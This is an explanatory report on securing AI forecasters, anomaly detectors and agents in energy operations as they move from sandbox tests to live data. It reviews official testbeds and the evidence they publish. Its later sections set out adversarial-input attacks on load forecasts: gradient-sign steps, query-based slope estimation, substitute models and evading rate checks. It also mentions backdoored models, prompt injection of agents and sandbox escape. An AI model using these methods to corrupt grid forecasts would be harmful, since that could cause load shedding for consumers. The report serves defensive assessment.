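# Securing AI tools as they move from sandbox testing to live operational data

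## What changes when a tested AI tool is connected to live data?

Operators of power grids, factories and IT services use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and sort alerts. They usually test a tool first in a sandbox, an environment separate from live systems, so that failures harm no one. If the tool does well, they connect it to a live operational data stream, which continuously delivers measurements, logs or messages from a running service and informs decisions about that service. The tool is then part of the service, and anyone who can interfere with its data may be able to disrupt the service too.

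Many of these streams come from operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controller that opens a valve or the system that trips a circuit breaker. An error in OT can injure people or wreck machinery, so engineers there use "safety" to mean freedom from physical harm and "security" to mean the protection of information and systems. Data have integrity when they are accurate, complete and unaltered except by authorised means. Preventing tampering is not enough to ensure integrity, because a faulty thermometer can send a wrong temperature that crosses the network unaltered. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. A good score on last winter's records gives assurance about how the tool handles those records, but how far that assurance extends to live data depends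 on what has changed since.

Energy companies are making this move now. Tim Jarvis, interim chief executive of Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, writes in the foreword to its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) that since May 2025 AI has gone from early pilots to increasing operational use in areas including forecasting and network operation. Yu (2026), the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, is more guarded. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* drew on around 80 survey submissions and more than 40 interviews and found the use of AI "partial rather than systemic", with promising applications often still in trials. Three months later, the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) still described a "persistent gap between pilots and business-as-usual deployment". Some tools are also withdrawn after going live. In an S&P Global survey of energy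 and utility companies, respondents classed 37% of the AI initiatives of the previous twelve months as successfully deployed and 34% as terminated, a figure that includes 9% withdrawn after deployment.

### The path of one reading

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a regional grid operator uses a machine-learning model to predict electricity demand from past load and the temperature at three weather stations. The model predicts 1,000 megawatts (MW) for a coming hour, and the operator schedules generation to match. If demand turns out higher, the operator has to call on standby plants held in reserve for such errors, and if it turns out lower, the operator has scheduled more generation than it needed.

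Suppose the air at one of the stations is at 7 °C and, for now, that the station belongs to the operator. A sensor turns the temperature into an electrical signal, which a local controller samples, converts to a number and timestamps. A supervisory system collects that number along with thousands of others and shows it to control-room staff, and a database called a historian stores it. A small program then calculates the model's inputs, called features. Here they are the mean of the three temperatures, also 7 °C, and the load at the same hour yesterday and a week ago. The model turns the features into a forecast of 1,000 MW. A person or another program turns the forecast into a generation schedule, which goes out as instructions to power stations, where other controllers act on them.

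A temperature reaches the model as a bare number, such as "7". Unless a record of when and how it was obtained comes with it, nothing shows whether the number is a fresh measurement, a stale one, or a value someone typed in.

Engineers map paths like this on the Purdue model, which divides industrial networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business computing at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI might be deployed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and seven other US and foreign government bodies. The table lists the guidance's examples alongside the steps of the invented forecast.

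| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA and its partners list | Step in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and for identifying deviations | Thermometer measures 7 °C |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state | Controller samples the signal and adds a time |
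| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators | Supervisory system collects and displays the reading |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators | Historian stores the reading; feature program and forecaster run beside it |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Corporate IT systems | Language models and agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats | Staff use the forecast for purchasing and cost planning |

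The list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show what operators run today. The grid also fits the layers less neatly than a single factory would. If a weather company owned the station, the reading would probably arrive over the internet and enter near the top, bypassing the operator's lower levels. The forecaster could just as well run on the business network and use exported data.

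The guidance dates from 3 December 2025 and is voluntary. It covers machine learning, large language models (systems trained on text to answer in text) and AI agents in OT, though CISA and its partners say it may also apply to older statistical models and rule-based automation. They ask operators to understand the technology, consider whether their setting needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight, including monitoring and failsafes. The guidance is expert advice and contains no experiments. Its most detailed example, a maintenance tool for a generator, is fictional, and several of the companies that contributed sell security products. It is useful for learning which risks experienced agencies worry about, but it offers little evidence of how often those problems occur.

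### What the connection alters

The forecaster's code can be identical on the day before it goes live and the day after. Four things around it are different.

Connecting the tool to live data changes who can influence its inputs. The testers chose every record in the sandbox, but live readings can be influenced by the technician who calibrates the thermometer, the telecoms company that carries the data, the supplier who maintains the controller remotely, and an intruder who gets into any of their systems. The tool itself can also let more people influence the inputs. CISA and its partners warn that AI can create new attack paths, especially where it adds connections reachable from the internet. They prefer that operators push data out to the tool rather than give it standing access to the OT network.

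Better forecasts often require more data feeds. According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), the start-up Open Climate Fix halved the solar forecasting errors of Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) by combining weather forecasts, satellite imagery and live generation readings. The figure comes from an independent review that Yu led, and Xinhua does not explain how the reduction was measured. Combining sources in this way is common, but each added source makes the forecast depend on more people being honest and more equipment working properly. The review could not settle the security questions this raises, because its terms of reference from the UK government excluded detailed assessment of cybersecurity policy.

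The freshness and completeness of the data also change. In a historical data set, late readings have usually come in, and someone has filled the gaps and removed obvious errors. A forecaster running at four in the afternoon has only the data that have arrived by then. Yu found that a lack of timely, usable data is a consistent constraint across the electricity sector. In many areas the data exist, but operators cannot get them as quickly or in as much detail as running the system requires. CISA and its partners point to older equipment without standard data formats and to delays when data travel through cloud services. A model that scored well on complete records may therefore sometimes run on incomplete ones, and its test score does not measure how well it performs on those.

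Once a tool is connected to live operations, errors in its output can affect the plant. A 60 MW error that would only be recorded in a results file during sandbox testing can lead control room staff to order 60 MW too much or too little generation. How quickly an error spreads depends on the checks between the output and the plant. CISA and its partners distinguish passive systems, whose recommendations can go through an ordinary approval process, from active ones that directly influence control, where problems can escalate before operators notice. Ofgem's examples include AI that controls battery storage in line with demand forecasts. It warns that poor implementation of such systems could cause inappropriate shutdowns, with cascading effects.

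Busier control rooms and pressure to save money both work against leaving plenty of room for error. The UK government reports that the number of instructions NESO issued to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. A person who has to approve more instructions has less time for each. Open Climate Fix's forecasts save £30 million a year in reserve costs, according to Xinhua, but reserve covers the operator when a forecast is wrong. The saving is worth having, but it means that part of a live forecaster's value comes from keeping less cover against its own mistakes, which a sandbox score on accuracy alone will not show.

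The last change is that a live tool may alter its own later data, because a running service, unlike recorded data, can react to a forecast. Suppose the invented operator pays households to delay their washing and car charging whenever the forecast is high. On a cold evening the forecaster predicts 1,100 MW, the households respond, and the meters record 1,050 MW. If the operator later retrains the model on that record without noting the payments, the model will fit a lower demand for cold evenings. The next time it is that cold, the model may forecast 1,050 MW, so the operator makes no payments and demand reaches 1,100 MW.

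Not every tool has this loop. A forecast used only to decide which power stations run has little effect on household demand, at least in the short term. Maintenance tools have the loop almost by design. In the fictional generator case that CISA and its partners describe, the tool is meant to warn of a failure 30 days ahead, and the risk they name is premature replacement. Once a crew has replaced the part, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, so nobody can tell from the record whether the warning was correct or a false alarm.

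### Attack, fault and drift

When a live forecast is wrong, the cause may be an attack, a fault or drift. In an attack, someone deliberately alters the data, the model or the software around it. A fault is an unintended breakage or mistake, such as a dead sensor, a lost connection or a measurement in the wrong unit. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the outcome, that makes a model less accurate even though every device works properly.

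Here is how alike they can look. Say the invented model adds 20 MW for each degree by which the mean temperature falls. The screen shows a mean of 7 °C and a forecast of 1,000 MW, and demand then comes in at 1,060 MW. Three different histories lead to that evening:

- **Attack.** All three stations are really at 4 °C. An intruder changes one reading to 13 °C, which lifts the mean to 7 °C and takes 60 MW off the forecast.
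- **Fault.** All three stations are again at 4 °C, but one sensor froze in the early afternoon, when it was 13 °C, and has repeated that value ever since.
- **Drift.** It really is 7 °C at every station. Since the operator trained the model, thousands of homes have replaced gas boilers with electric heat pumps, and an evening at 7 °C now takes 60 MW more than it did.

The on-screen summary and the shortfall are the same under drift, the attack and the fault. The individual readings help the operator identify drift, because the three stations agree in that case, while in the other two cases one station differs from the others by nine degrees. To tell an intruder from a frozen sensor, the operator needs evidence from outside the forecast, such as a log of who changed what or a technician's visit to the station.

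Drift, sensor faults and attacks need different remedies, and the remedy for one can make another worse. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but if those data are false, the model will learn the false patterns. Replacing a thermometer fixes a frozen sensor but does not stop an intruder who can still rewrite its readings. Past records are also more useful for predicting faults than attacks. Sensor failures don't depend on how tight supply is, so an operator can use old records to estimate how often a failure will cause harm. An attacker can wait for the evening when 60 MW matters most, or keep the change small enough to pass existing checks.

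Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Ofgem lists ageing and changes in the sampling and timing of signals among the reasons an AI component and its surroundings change over time. A thermometer that reads slightly warmer every month is faulty, but the fault looks like drift in the data. A new controller that samples less often may work correctly and still make the model less reliable.

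### Forecasters, anomaly detectors and agents

The hypothetical forecaster is easy to supervise in one respect, because meters show the actual demand within hours and anyone can compare it with the forecast.

An anomaly detector flags readings or behaviour that depart from a normal pattern. Feedback on whether it was right arrives more slowly and with gaps. An alarm may send a technician to look, but nobody is sent when there is no alarm, so a missed fault can stay hidden until something breaks. False alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error, as CISA and its partners note. If the plant's normal running drifts over time, a detector that learned the old pattern may also raise alarms about healthy equipment.

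AI agents are harder still to secure. An agent is software that takes in data, makes decisions and starts actions with little or no human oversight, and many now use a large language model. In an operations centre, an agent might read alerts and maintenance notes, write a summary and open a repair ticket. Its input is largely text, some of it from strangers, and the model may treat a sentence in that text as an instruction. Operators can't check the summary against a later meter reading. Replaying an incident may not reproduce the error, because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can give different answers. According to CISA, language models belong mostly at levels 4 and 5, away from direct control, and the agencies advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. An agent at those levels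 can still do harm if operators act on a false summary, or if it has permission to send commands to systems at lower levels.

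## What does a sandbox test show, and what does it leave open?

Engineers can run tests on a forecaster in a sandbox that no operator would allow on a working grid, because no household will lose power. They can feed it a false temperature on the coldest evening of the year, cut off two of its three weather stations, or hire someone to break into its data feed. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, built an emulation system for this purpose, in which software stands in for an industrial plant's equipment and networks. *SCEPTRE* explains that critical systems are hard to assess directly because they are in use, and that studying how failures spread requires a model of both the computers and the physical process. NLR, a US energy laboratory, has a similar facility connected to real devices, where teams can attack AI models in isolation.

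Testers can also run the forecast for the same evening twice, once with the true readings and once with a false one, and attribute any difference to the false reading. In the invented attack, that difference was 60 MW. Because the testers made the change themselves, they know how many altered readings a detector should have caught, whereas on a live system nobody can count the alterations that went unnoticed.

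A sandbox is good at exposing weaknesses. If one altered reading throws off a tool's forecast every time testers repeat the run, the operator has reason to fix or reject the tool, even if its average score is good. A pass is harder to interpret, because the tool may be sound or the test may have missed its weak points.

### What the current schemes test

Ofgem decided on 3 June 2026 to run a twelve-month pilot of an AI technical sandbox. According to Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), energy companies and their partners will test defined uses of AI in an environment separate from live systems, where nothing they do affects consumers. They will examine a tool's outputs, performance and explainability, parts of its data pipeline, and how it would fit into existing work. The data will be representative, anonymised or synthetic (generated by a program instead of measured),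 though participants may use operational data if they meet governance, security and legal conditions. Ofgem stresses that taking part does not imply that a tool has regulatory approval or is fit for deployment.

Ofgem plans to publish guidance for participants in autumn 2026, open applications in late autumn and begin testing in early 2027. It expects to publish lessons from the pilot by the end of 2027. On that timetable, the pilot had not yet opened in early October 2026.

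It is also too early to know exactly what the pilot will measure. Ofgem has not prescribed technical methods. It will judge each tool against agreed success criteria but leaves the detail to the guidance, so two companies could test similar forecasters against different limits and produce results that cannot be compared. The trade association Energy UK (2026) asked Ofgem for a "clear, narrow focus", at least during the pilot. That would help, because testing several forecasters in the same way would show more than testing a forecaster, a chatbot and a maintenance tool once each.

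Ofgem runs other schemes with similar names. It describes its AI Reg Lab as a table-top exercise in which applicants check real or hypothetical uses of AI against Ofgem's guidance and the wider rules. The Association of Meter Operators' *Ofgem AI Reg Lab* concludes from the July 2026 findings that clear accountability, effective governance and attention to consumers are needed. A table-top exercise can help settle who is accountable for a bad forecast, but it can't measure how often bad forecasts occur. Ofgem's Energy Regulation Sandbox, despite its name, hosts live trials in the market.

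The Mjölnir AI Testbed, which the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched in April 2026, is one of two US schemes that concentrate on attacks. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities and suppliers upload their models and run a variety of attacks on them. The tests measure how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or an intrusion. Users can then see which model is most robust and by what margin. Neither that announcement nor FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* gives any test results.

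Sandia's STAISYS project places the AI inside an emulated energy system and simulates attacks on the combined system. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes plans to develop realistic threat models, which specify who might attack and how. The team will also run experiments at scale to estimate the damage from each type of attack and the uncertainty in that estimate. If a test of the model alone showed that a false reading lowers a forecast by 60 MW, an emulated grid could show whether a 60 MW shortfall matters. Sandia's August 2026 account gives the project's goals but no findings.

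All three schemes are sensible, but none has published evidence that an operator could use to judge how well a particular kind of tool holds up. For now, operators have to decide how much to rely on a sandbox pass mostly by reasoning about the tests.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the operator counts a forecast that misses actual demand by 60 MW or more as a failure, and the hypothetical forecaster runs for 300 test hours without one. Let *p* be the chance of failure in any one hour, and assume for now that the hours are independent, meaning a failure in one hour doesn't change the chance of failure in another. The chance of 300 passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

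A clean record becomes less likely as *p* increases. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.99%. For any large number of runs *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 300 runs, this gives 1%.

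A forecaster that runs every hour makes 8,760 forecasts a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean about 88 failures. A tool that failed that often would still have had about a 5% chance of passing the test. The figure of 88 is not a prediction, and the true number could be zero.

To bring the bound down to one failure a year, the operator would need about 26,000 clean runs (3 × 8,760 = 26,280), which is three years of hourly forecasts. A computer can replay three years of records quickly, which is one advantage of a sandbox over waiting for live experience. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 140 failures a year.

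These figures are too optimistic if the hours are not independent, and consecutive hours rarely are. Three hundred consecutive hours is twelve and a half days, which may include just one or two spells of weather. If the forecaster's failures depend entirely on the type of day, the operator has about twelve observations rather than 300. Twelve days without a failure are compatible with failure on as many as 22% of days, or about 80 days a year.

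The calculation also holds only if the test hours resemble the hours in which the tool will work. If the testers took their 300 hours from a mild autumn with no freezing hours, they would miss a model's tendency to fail in half of all hours below freezing. If 2% of the year is that cold, about 175 hours, the model would fail about 88 times a year, mostly when people need heating. Drawing the 300 hours at random from a whole year would include about six freezing hours and give the testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even then, they would have tested last year's relation between temperature and demand, and the bound no longer holds if thousands of homes have since installed heat pumps.

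### Rare events and synthetic data

A random sample can easily miss the rarest conditions. An event that occurs in one hour in a thousand takes up about nine hours a year, and a random sample of 300 hours has a 74% chance of missing it. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that even a very large test campaign can miss rare hazards if its scenarios don't include them. The paper calls for testers to declare which events they plan to cover, record which ones they ran, and report the uncertainty about the rest.

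Synthetic data is useful because it lets testers create rare conditions. Respondents to Ofgem's consultation wanted it partly for that purpose and partly because companies find it hard to share real data. A tester can generate a hundred ice storms even if the region has had only two. The results show how the model behaves in the simulated storms, but the tester needs other evidence to judge how often real storms will occur and whether they will resemble the simulated ones.

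The more serious weakness is that a synthetic data set contains only the patterns its makers put in, and they may share the model developers' mistaken beliefs. The invented model adds 20 MW to its demand forecast for each degree the temperature falls. If engineers generate test data with the same figure, the model will score almost perfectly. Suppose new heat pumps have raised the real figure to 30 MW for temperatures below 7 °C. On a night of −3 °C, ten degrees colder than the 7 °C evening for which the model forecast 1,000 MW, it will predict 1,200 MW, but demand will reach 1,300 MW. Testing on more synthetic data generated the same way would not reveal this error.

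Real records partly solve this problem. Testers can hold back data from a recent period that neither the model's developers nor the makers of the synthetic data have used, then compare the model's scores on the real and synthetic data. This can expose a wrong assumption about ordinary cold weather, but it can't confirm how an event that has never occurred would unfold.

### Simulated equipment

A sandbox also has to imitate the connections around the model. In *Call for input AI Technical Sandbox*, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, told Ofgem that accurate modelling requires representative energy-system data. It suggested making the sandbox compatible with existing digital twins, which are virtual copies of real assets. But Singh and colleagues note that someone may change a twin's data source, sampling rate or calibration without anyone updating the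 claims that rely on the twin.

A sandbox test can misrepresent how quickly a tool will work in live operation. Many simulators advance in fixed steps and wait for the model to finish before taking the next one, so a forecast that takes ten minutes to compute seems to arrive instantly. On the live grid, conditions would have changed by then. A test environment can also make a tool look slower than it is. In T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues*, a member of a Sandia team reports that its anomaly detector ran faster on a small single-board computer than in emulation. The team also began testing the detector at a solar farm in New Mexico in summer 2024.

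Testers can replace the simulation in steps, first connecting the production software to a simulated plant, then swapping in real controllers and measuring their response times. Each swap removes one assumption but leaves others. If a real controller is attached to a poor model of a power station, the test will show realistic response times, but under conditions the real station wouldn't produce. Live trials can answer more questions, but they expose the service to any problems the earlier tests missed.

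### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound doesn't hold against an attacker. It limits the share of hours that go wrong when conditions arise in their usual proportions, and an attacker can change those proportions. If one combination of inputs in a million makes the forecaster fail, 300 random runs will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it and can send it every hour will make the forecaster fail every hour.

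Testers therefore need to attack the tool on purpose, and how they do it matters a great deal. Suppose the operator installs a check that rejects any temperature that jumps by more than 3 °C in an hour. The testers run a thousand recorded attacks, each of which raises a reading by 9 °C at once, and the check stops them all. An attacker who knows about the check can raise the reading by 3 °C an hour and, if the air temperature is steady, reach the same false value in three hours. The thousand blocked attacks all used one method, so the perfect score is little evidence that the check would stop a different one.

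In an adaptive test, the attacking team can study the defence and change tactics after every failed attempt. When testing the forecaster, the team should know which checks are in place, have the access an intruder might realistically gain, and try to cause the largest forecast error it can without setting off an alarm. The report should state what the team knew, how many attempts it made and how large an error it caused. "The team could not shift the forecast by more than 15 MW in 5,000 attempts" is much more useful than "the tool blocked 99% of attacks", but it still describes only what one team achieved with limited resources, and a better team might cause a larger error.

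Some official schemes are moving this way. In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir for testing language models and AI agents. According to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one or more elements at a time, such as the instructions, available tools or surroundings, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. The department reasons that a fixed set of challenges may not show how a system will perform in a changing operational setting.

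Raising the difficulty shows when a system fails against one type of attack, but an attacker may use another, so this is not the same as letting a skilled team choose its own methods. Mjölnir's comparisons between models deserve the same caution. A model that withstands the testbed's attacks better than another may still be the easier target for someone who designs an attack specifically for it. The launch announcement does not state whether testers tailor their attacks to each model.

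Some weaknesses also stay hidden until a particular trigger appears. Singh and colleagues cite BadVLA, a study of AI models that control robots, in which a model with a planted backdoor performed normally on ordinary tasks but went wrong when the trigger appeared. The experiments took place in simulation, and a forecasting model is very different from one that controls a robot. Still, they illustrate why more ordinary test runs cannot rule out tampering by whoever trained or supplied a model.

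### From a test result to a claim about live use

Singh and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, have proposed a way to decide how much a sandbox result supports. They start by separating what the testers observed from what the operator wants to conclude. "The forecaster passed these 300 hours" is an observation. "The forecaster is safe to use for scheduling generation" is a claim about deployment, and the observation supports it only if six kinds of assumption hold:

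- **Fidelity:** the test readings, timing and equipment resemble the real ones where it matters.
- **Coverage:** the tests include the events and attackers that the claim is about.
- **Observability:** the testers recorded what they would need to notice and explain a failure.
- **Containment:** the experiment could not cause harm beyond agreed limits.
- **Transfer:** there is a reason to expect the same behaviour in the live setting.
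- **Governance:** the right people review the evidence, and it enters the decision properly.

They then grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions. Five concern the basic experiment, including how closely the sensed world matches reality and whether someone else could repeat the run. Seven concern realism and integration, among them timing, network behaviour, the physical plant's response, the range of attacks and faults, and direct comparison with field results. The other three are scale, openness to inspection and governance records. Each gets a grade of Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. For a claim *D*, reviewers identify the dimensions that the claim cannot do without, and the lowest grade among them becomes the cap:

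L(*D*) = min e(*d*), taken over every dimension *d* necessary to *D*,

where e(*d*) is the grade on that dimension. If public evidence is too thin to give a grade, it counts as Absent for this purpose.

One of Singh and colleagues' worked examples concerns SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments. They rate the setup Strong on observability, containment and network realism, but Weak on whether the attacks represent those the target plant would face and Weak on transfer from one plant to another. A claim that a detector is ready to protect a working water plant because it catches attacks on SWaT therefore gets no higher than Weak. The evidence can still support a narrower claim about how the detector behaved on the testbed against the attacks recorded there.

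The rule helps the operator decide what to do next. If the forecaster's only Weak grade is for attacks, another 10,000 ordinary hours will not raise the cap, and the operator should spend the money on a team of attackers. The operator can also change the claim. A separate limit on how far a forecast may move the generation schedule could make some of the forecaster's mistakes tolerable, if the limit has been tested and does not depend on the same thermometers.

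Applying the rule to the current schemes gives a stern result, partly because so little is public.

| Scheme | What it tests | Results in its public announcements | Evidence still needed for a claim about live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofgem's AI technical sandbox | Participants' own uses of AI, on agreed data and criteria | None; first tests due in early 2027 | Common measures, attack tests, comparison with live performance |
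| Mjölnir | Uploaded models under attack | None | Timing, networks and plant response around the model; attacks tailored to it |
| STAISYS | AI inside emulated energy systems under simulated attack | None; goals only | Comparison of the emulation with real equipment |
| Stormbreaker | Language models and agents in varied settings | None | Proof that limits on an agent's permissions hold on real accounts |

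On the published evidence, a claim that any tool is safe for live use because it passed one of these schemes would rate no higher than Absent. That rating applies to the evidence, not to the laboratories' work. Mjölnir's operators may hold detailed results that they have good reason not to publish, since a list of successful attacks on energy models would help attackers. A utility that uses the testbed should ask to see the evidence for its own model.

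The framework works best as a check against claiming too much, but it has weaknesses. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades in their comparisons themselves, and they report no new experiments to show that operators who follow the rule make better decisions. The result depends heavily on which dimensions are chosen as necessary, and a company eager to deploy has an incentive to leave out an awkward one. Singh and colleagues say nobody may drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but enforcing this takes an independent reviewer. Using the minimum grade is also crude, because a claim with one Weak support gets the same cap as a claim with six. They acknowledge that even Strong grades throughout would not prove a tool safe, since separately tested parts can fail in combination.

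### Checking the sandbox itself

All of this depends on the sandbox being sound. Singh and colleagues list ten classes of threat to it, describing each by the attacker, the boundary they cross, what they reach and the control that should stop them. Some threats let harm spread beyond the sandbox. For example, the tool under test might get out through a network connection, or a command meant for a simulated valve might reach a real one. Other threats corrupt the evidence. A supplier might tamper with part of the simulator, a member of staff might leave out failed runs, or a manager might present participation in a trial as a certificate of safety. Ofgem's statement that its pilot implies no approval directly addresses this last threat, but it only helps people who read it.

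Each scheme is exposed to different threats on the list. Mjölnir takes in models from many organisations, so a flaw in the platform could expose one company's model to another. Ofgem's pilot may hold operational data, and a leak could reveal how a network runs. This is presumably why Ofgem requires access controls and wants participants to use no more data than they need. STAISYS depends on its emulation, so an undetected change to it could spoil thousands of runs at once.

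AI developers disclosed in 2026 that misconfigured tests had reached real systems, so testers also need to check that the sandbox is separated from live systems. Singh and colleagues recommend testing whether traffic can leave the sandbox and keeping a record that each control was active during the run. A network diagram from the planning stage shows only what the engineers meant to build. If the sandbox includes real equipment, Singh and colleagues also recommend an emergency stop that works independently of the AI, and measuring how long it takes to act under load.

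## How can altered inputs corrupt a forecast and the decisions based on it?

An attacker may be able to corrupt a forecast by changing a few of the temperatures that go into it, without breaking into the forecasting system. Security researchers use the term "adversarial input" for an input that an attacker has chosen to make a model go wrong. This attack leaves the trained model unchanged, unlike data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

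A competent attacker looks for the most harmful change that is small enough to pass for ordinary weather or sensor error. Reporting 40 °C in January would shift the forecast a long way, but control-room staff would discard the reading.

### The attacker's problem

Let *x* stand for the true inputs, *f*(*x*) for the forecast and *δ* for the changes the attacker makes. An attacker who wants the lowest possible forecast has this problem:

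minimise *f*(*x* + *δ*), with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every input *i*

Here *ε* is the largest change the attacker is willing to make to any one input. To push the forecast up, the attacker maximises *f*(*x* + *δ*) under the same limit. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the data instead of the model, and does so to increase the model's errors instead of reducing them.

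Suppose the hypothetical grid operator runs a second, simpler forecaster for one district, where demand is about 600 MW. For each 1 °C drop in a weather station's reading, the forecaster adds 5 MW for the first station, 4 MW for the second and 3 MW for the third. If an attacker raises all three readings by 3 °C, the forecast drops by (5 + 4 + 3) × 3 = 36 MW. Raising only the first station's reading by the same amount lowers the forecast by 15 MW.

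For any linear forecaster like this one, the worst possible shift is *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. An attacker can therefore shift the forecast further when there are more inputs, even if each one can move only slightly. Random errors are a poor guide to deliberate ones. If each thermometer were wrong by 3 °C in a random direction, the errors would lower the forecast by the full 36 MW only one time in eight. With 10,000 inputs of equal weight, random errors mostly cancel, and their typical combined effect is about a hundredth of what an attacker gets by pushing every input in the harmful direction.

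### How a wrong forecast becomes a shortage

Grid operators commonly plan in two stages. The day before, they use the forecast to decide which power stations to switch on, allowing for how long each takes to start, how long it must then run, and how quickly it can change its output. This step is called unit commitment. On the day, they divide the actual demand among the running stations at the lowest cost they can manage, a step called economic dispatch.

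A false forecast does its damage mainly in the first stage, because a power plant that takes eight hours to start can't supply electricity at six in the evening unless the operator started it that morning. Suppose the district's true demand will be 600 MW and the operator keeps 30 MW in reserve. The attack on all three stations cuts the forecast to 564 MW, so the operator has 594 MW available, 6 MW too little. If no other supply can start in time, the operator has to disconnect some customers (load shedding). The attack on the first station alone makes the forecast 15 MW too low, which the reserve covers.

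If the forecast is too high by the same amount, the operator prepares for 636 MW and pays to start and fuel a plant it doesn't need, but nobody loses electricity. To cause a blackout, an attacker therefore needs a forecast that is too low by more than the reserve. A forecast that is too high may suit an attacker who wants to sell power at a high price or just waste the operator's money.

An attacker can distort how fast demand is forecast to rise, as well as total demand. Demand climbs steeply on many mornings, and the running stations must keep up with it. If the false forecast shows a slower rise, the operator may schedule stations that have enough capacity but can't raise their output fast enough.

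### Finding the harmful change

With full knowledge of the model, which researchers call white-box access, the attacker can calculate the slope of the forecast with respect to each input. In the district forecaster the slopes are just the weights. In a neural network they change as the inputs change, so the attacker works in small steps, nudging every input in the harmful direction, recalculating the slopes and stopping at the limit *ε*. If the aim is a low forecast, each step is

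*x* ← *x* − *α* · sign(slope of *f* at *x*)

where *α* is the step size. Only the sign of each slope matters, so each step moves every input by the same amount.

An attacker who can't see inside the model but can submit inputs and read the resulting forecasts can estimate the slopes instead. This is a black-box attack. For input *k*, the attacker asks for two forecasts, one with that input slightly higher and one with it slightly lower:

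slope ≈ [*f*(*x* + *h* at input *k*) − *f*(*x* − *h* at input *k*)] / 2*h*

The district forecast is 599.5 MW when the first station is 0.1 °C warmer and 600.5 MW when it is 0.1 °C colder. That is a change of −1 MW over 0.2 °C, or −5 MW per degree, which is the station's weight. At two queries per weight, finding all three weights takes six queries. A neural network that takes 24 hourly temperatures from each of five cities has 120 temperature inputs, so each step of the attack would need 240 queries.

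A third method needs no access to the forecaster. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar historical data, uses it to find a harmful change to the inputs, and makes the same change to the real system's inputs, hoping the two models share weaknesses.

### The 2019 studies of load forecasting

Chen, Tan and Zhang tested both black-box methods on forecasts of Swiss electricity demand. They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly load from January 2015 to May 2017, day-ahead weather forecasts for major Swiss cities, and calendar information. They let the attacker alter the temperatures by up to 4 °F (about 2.2 °C). The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual load.

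| Forecaster | True temperatures | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Even the model that was most accurate on clean data performed six to eight times worse under attack. With the recurrent network, changing the temperature input by only 1 °F (0.6 °C) moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, on a system whose load usually lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Real warming of that size seems unlikely to change Swiss demand that much, so the attack was probably exploiting peculiarities of the model as well as the true link between weather and demand.

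Chen and colleagues trained the substitute model on the same data as the target, which gave the substitute attack a large advantage. They acknowledge that a smaller or different data set could weaken the attack. In both black-box attacks, the attacker also knew which family of model the operator used.

To test the effects of these errors, they ran the two planning stages on a simplified power system with seven generators, no transmission limits and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. Over ten weeks, temperature changes of up to 4 °F led to load shedding on 27% of days with the substitute attack and 31% with the query attack. Generators failed to keep up with the rise or fall in demand on 90% and 86% of days, respectively. When the attacker pushed forecasts up instead, the main result was higher cost. On some days, the extra cost was four or five times the normal hourly operating cost of about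 $72,000.

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, added the network. It used two standard test grids from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), with 14 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each bus with customers had its own forecast, and the attacker could alter only some of these forecasts. If the attacker knew the grid's layout, a search program looked for lines and generators close to their limits. It then tried raising and lowering the forecast of a nearby load, kept whichever change disturbed the schedule more, and repeated this until the schedule changed or the budget ran out.

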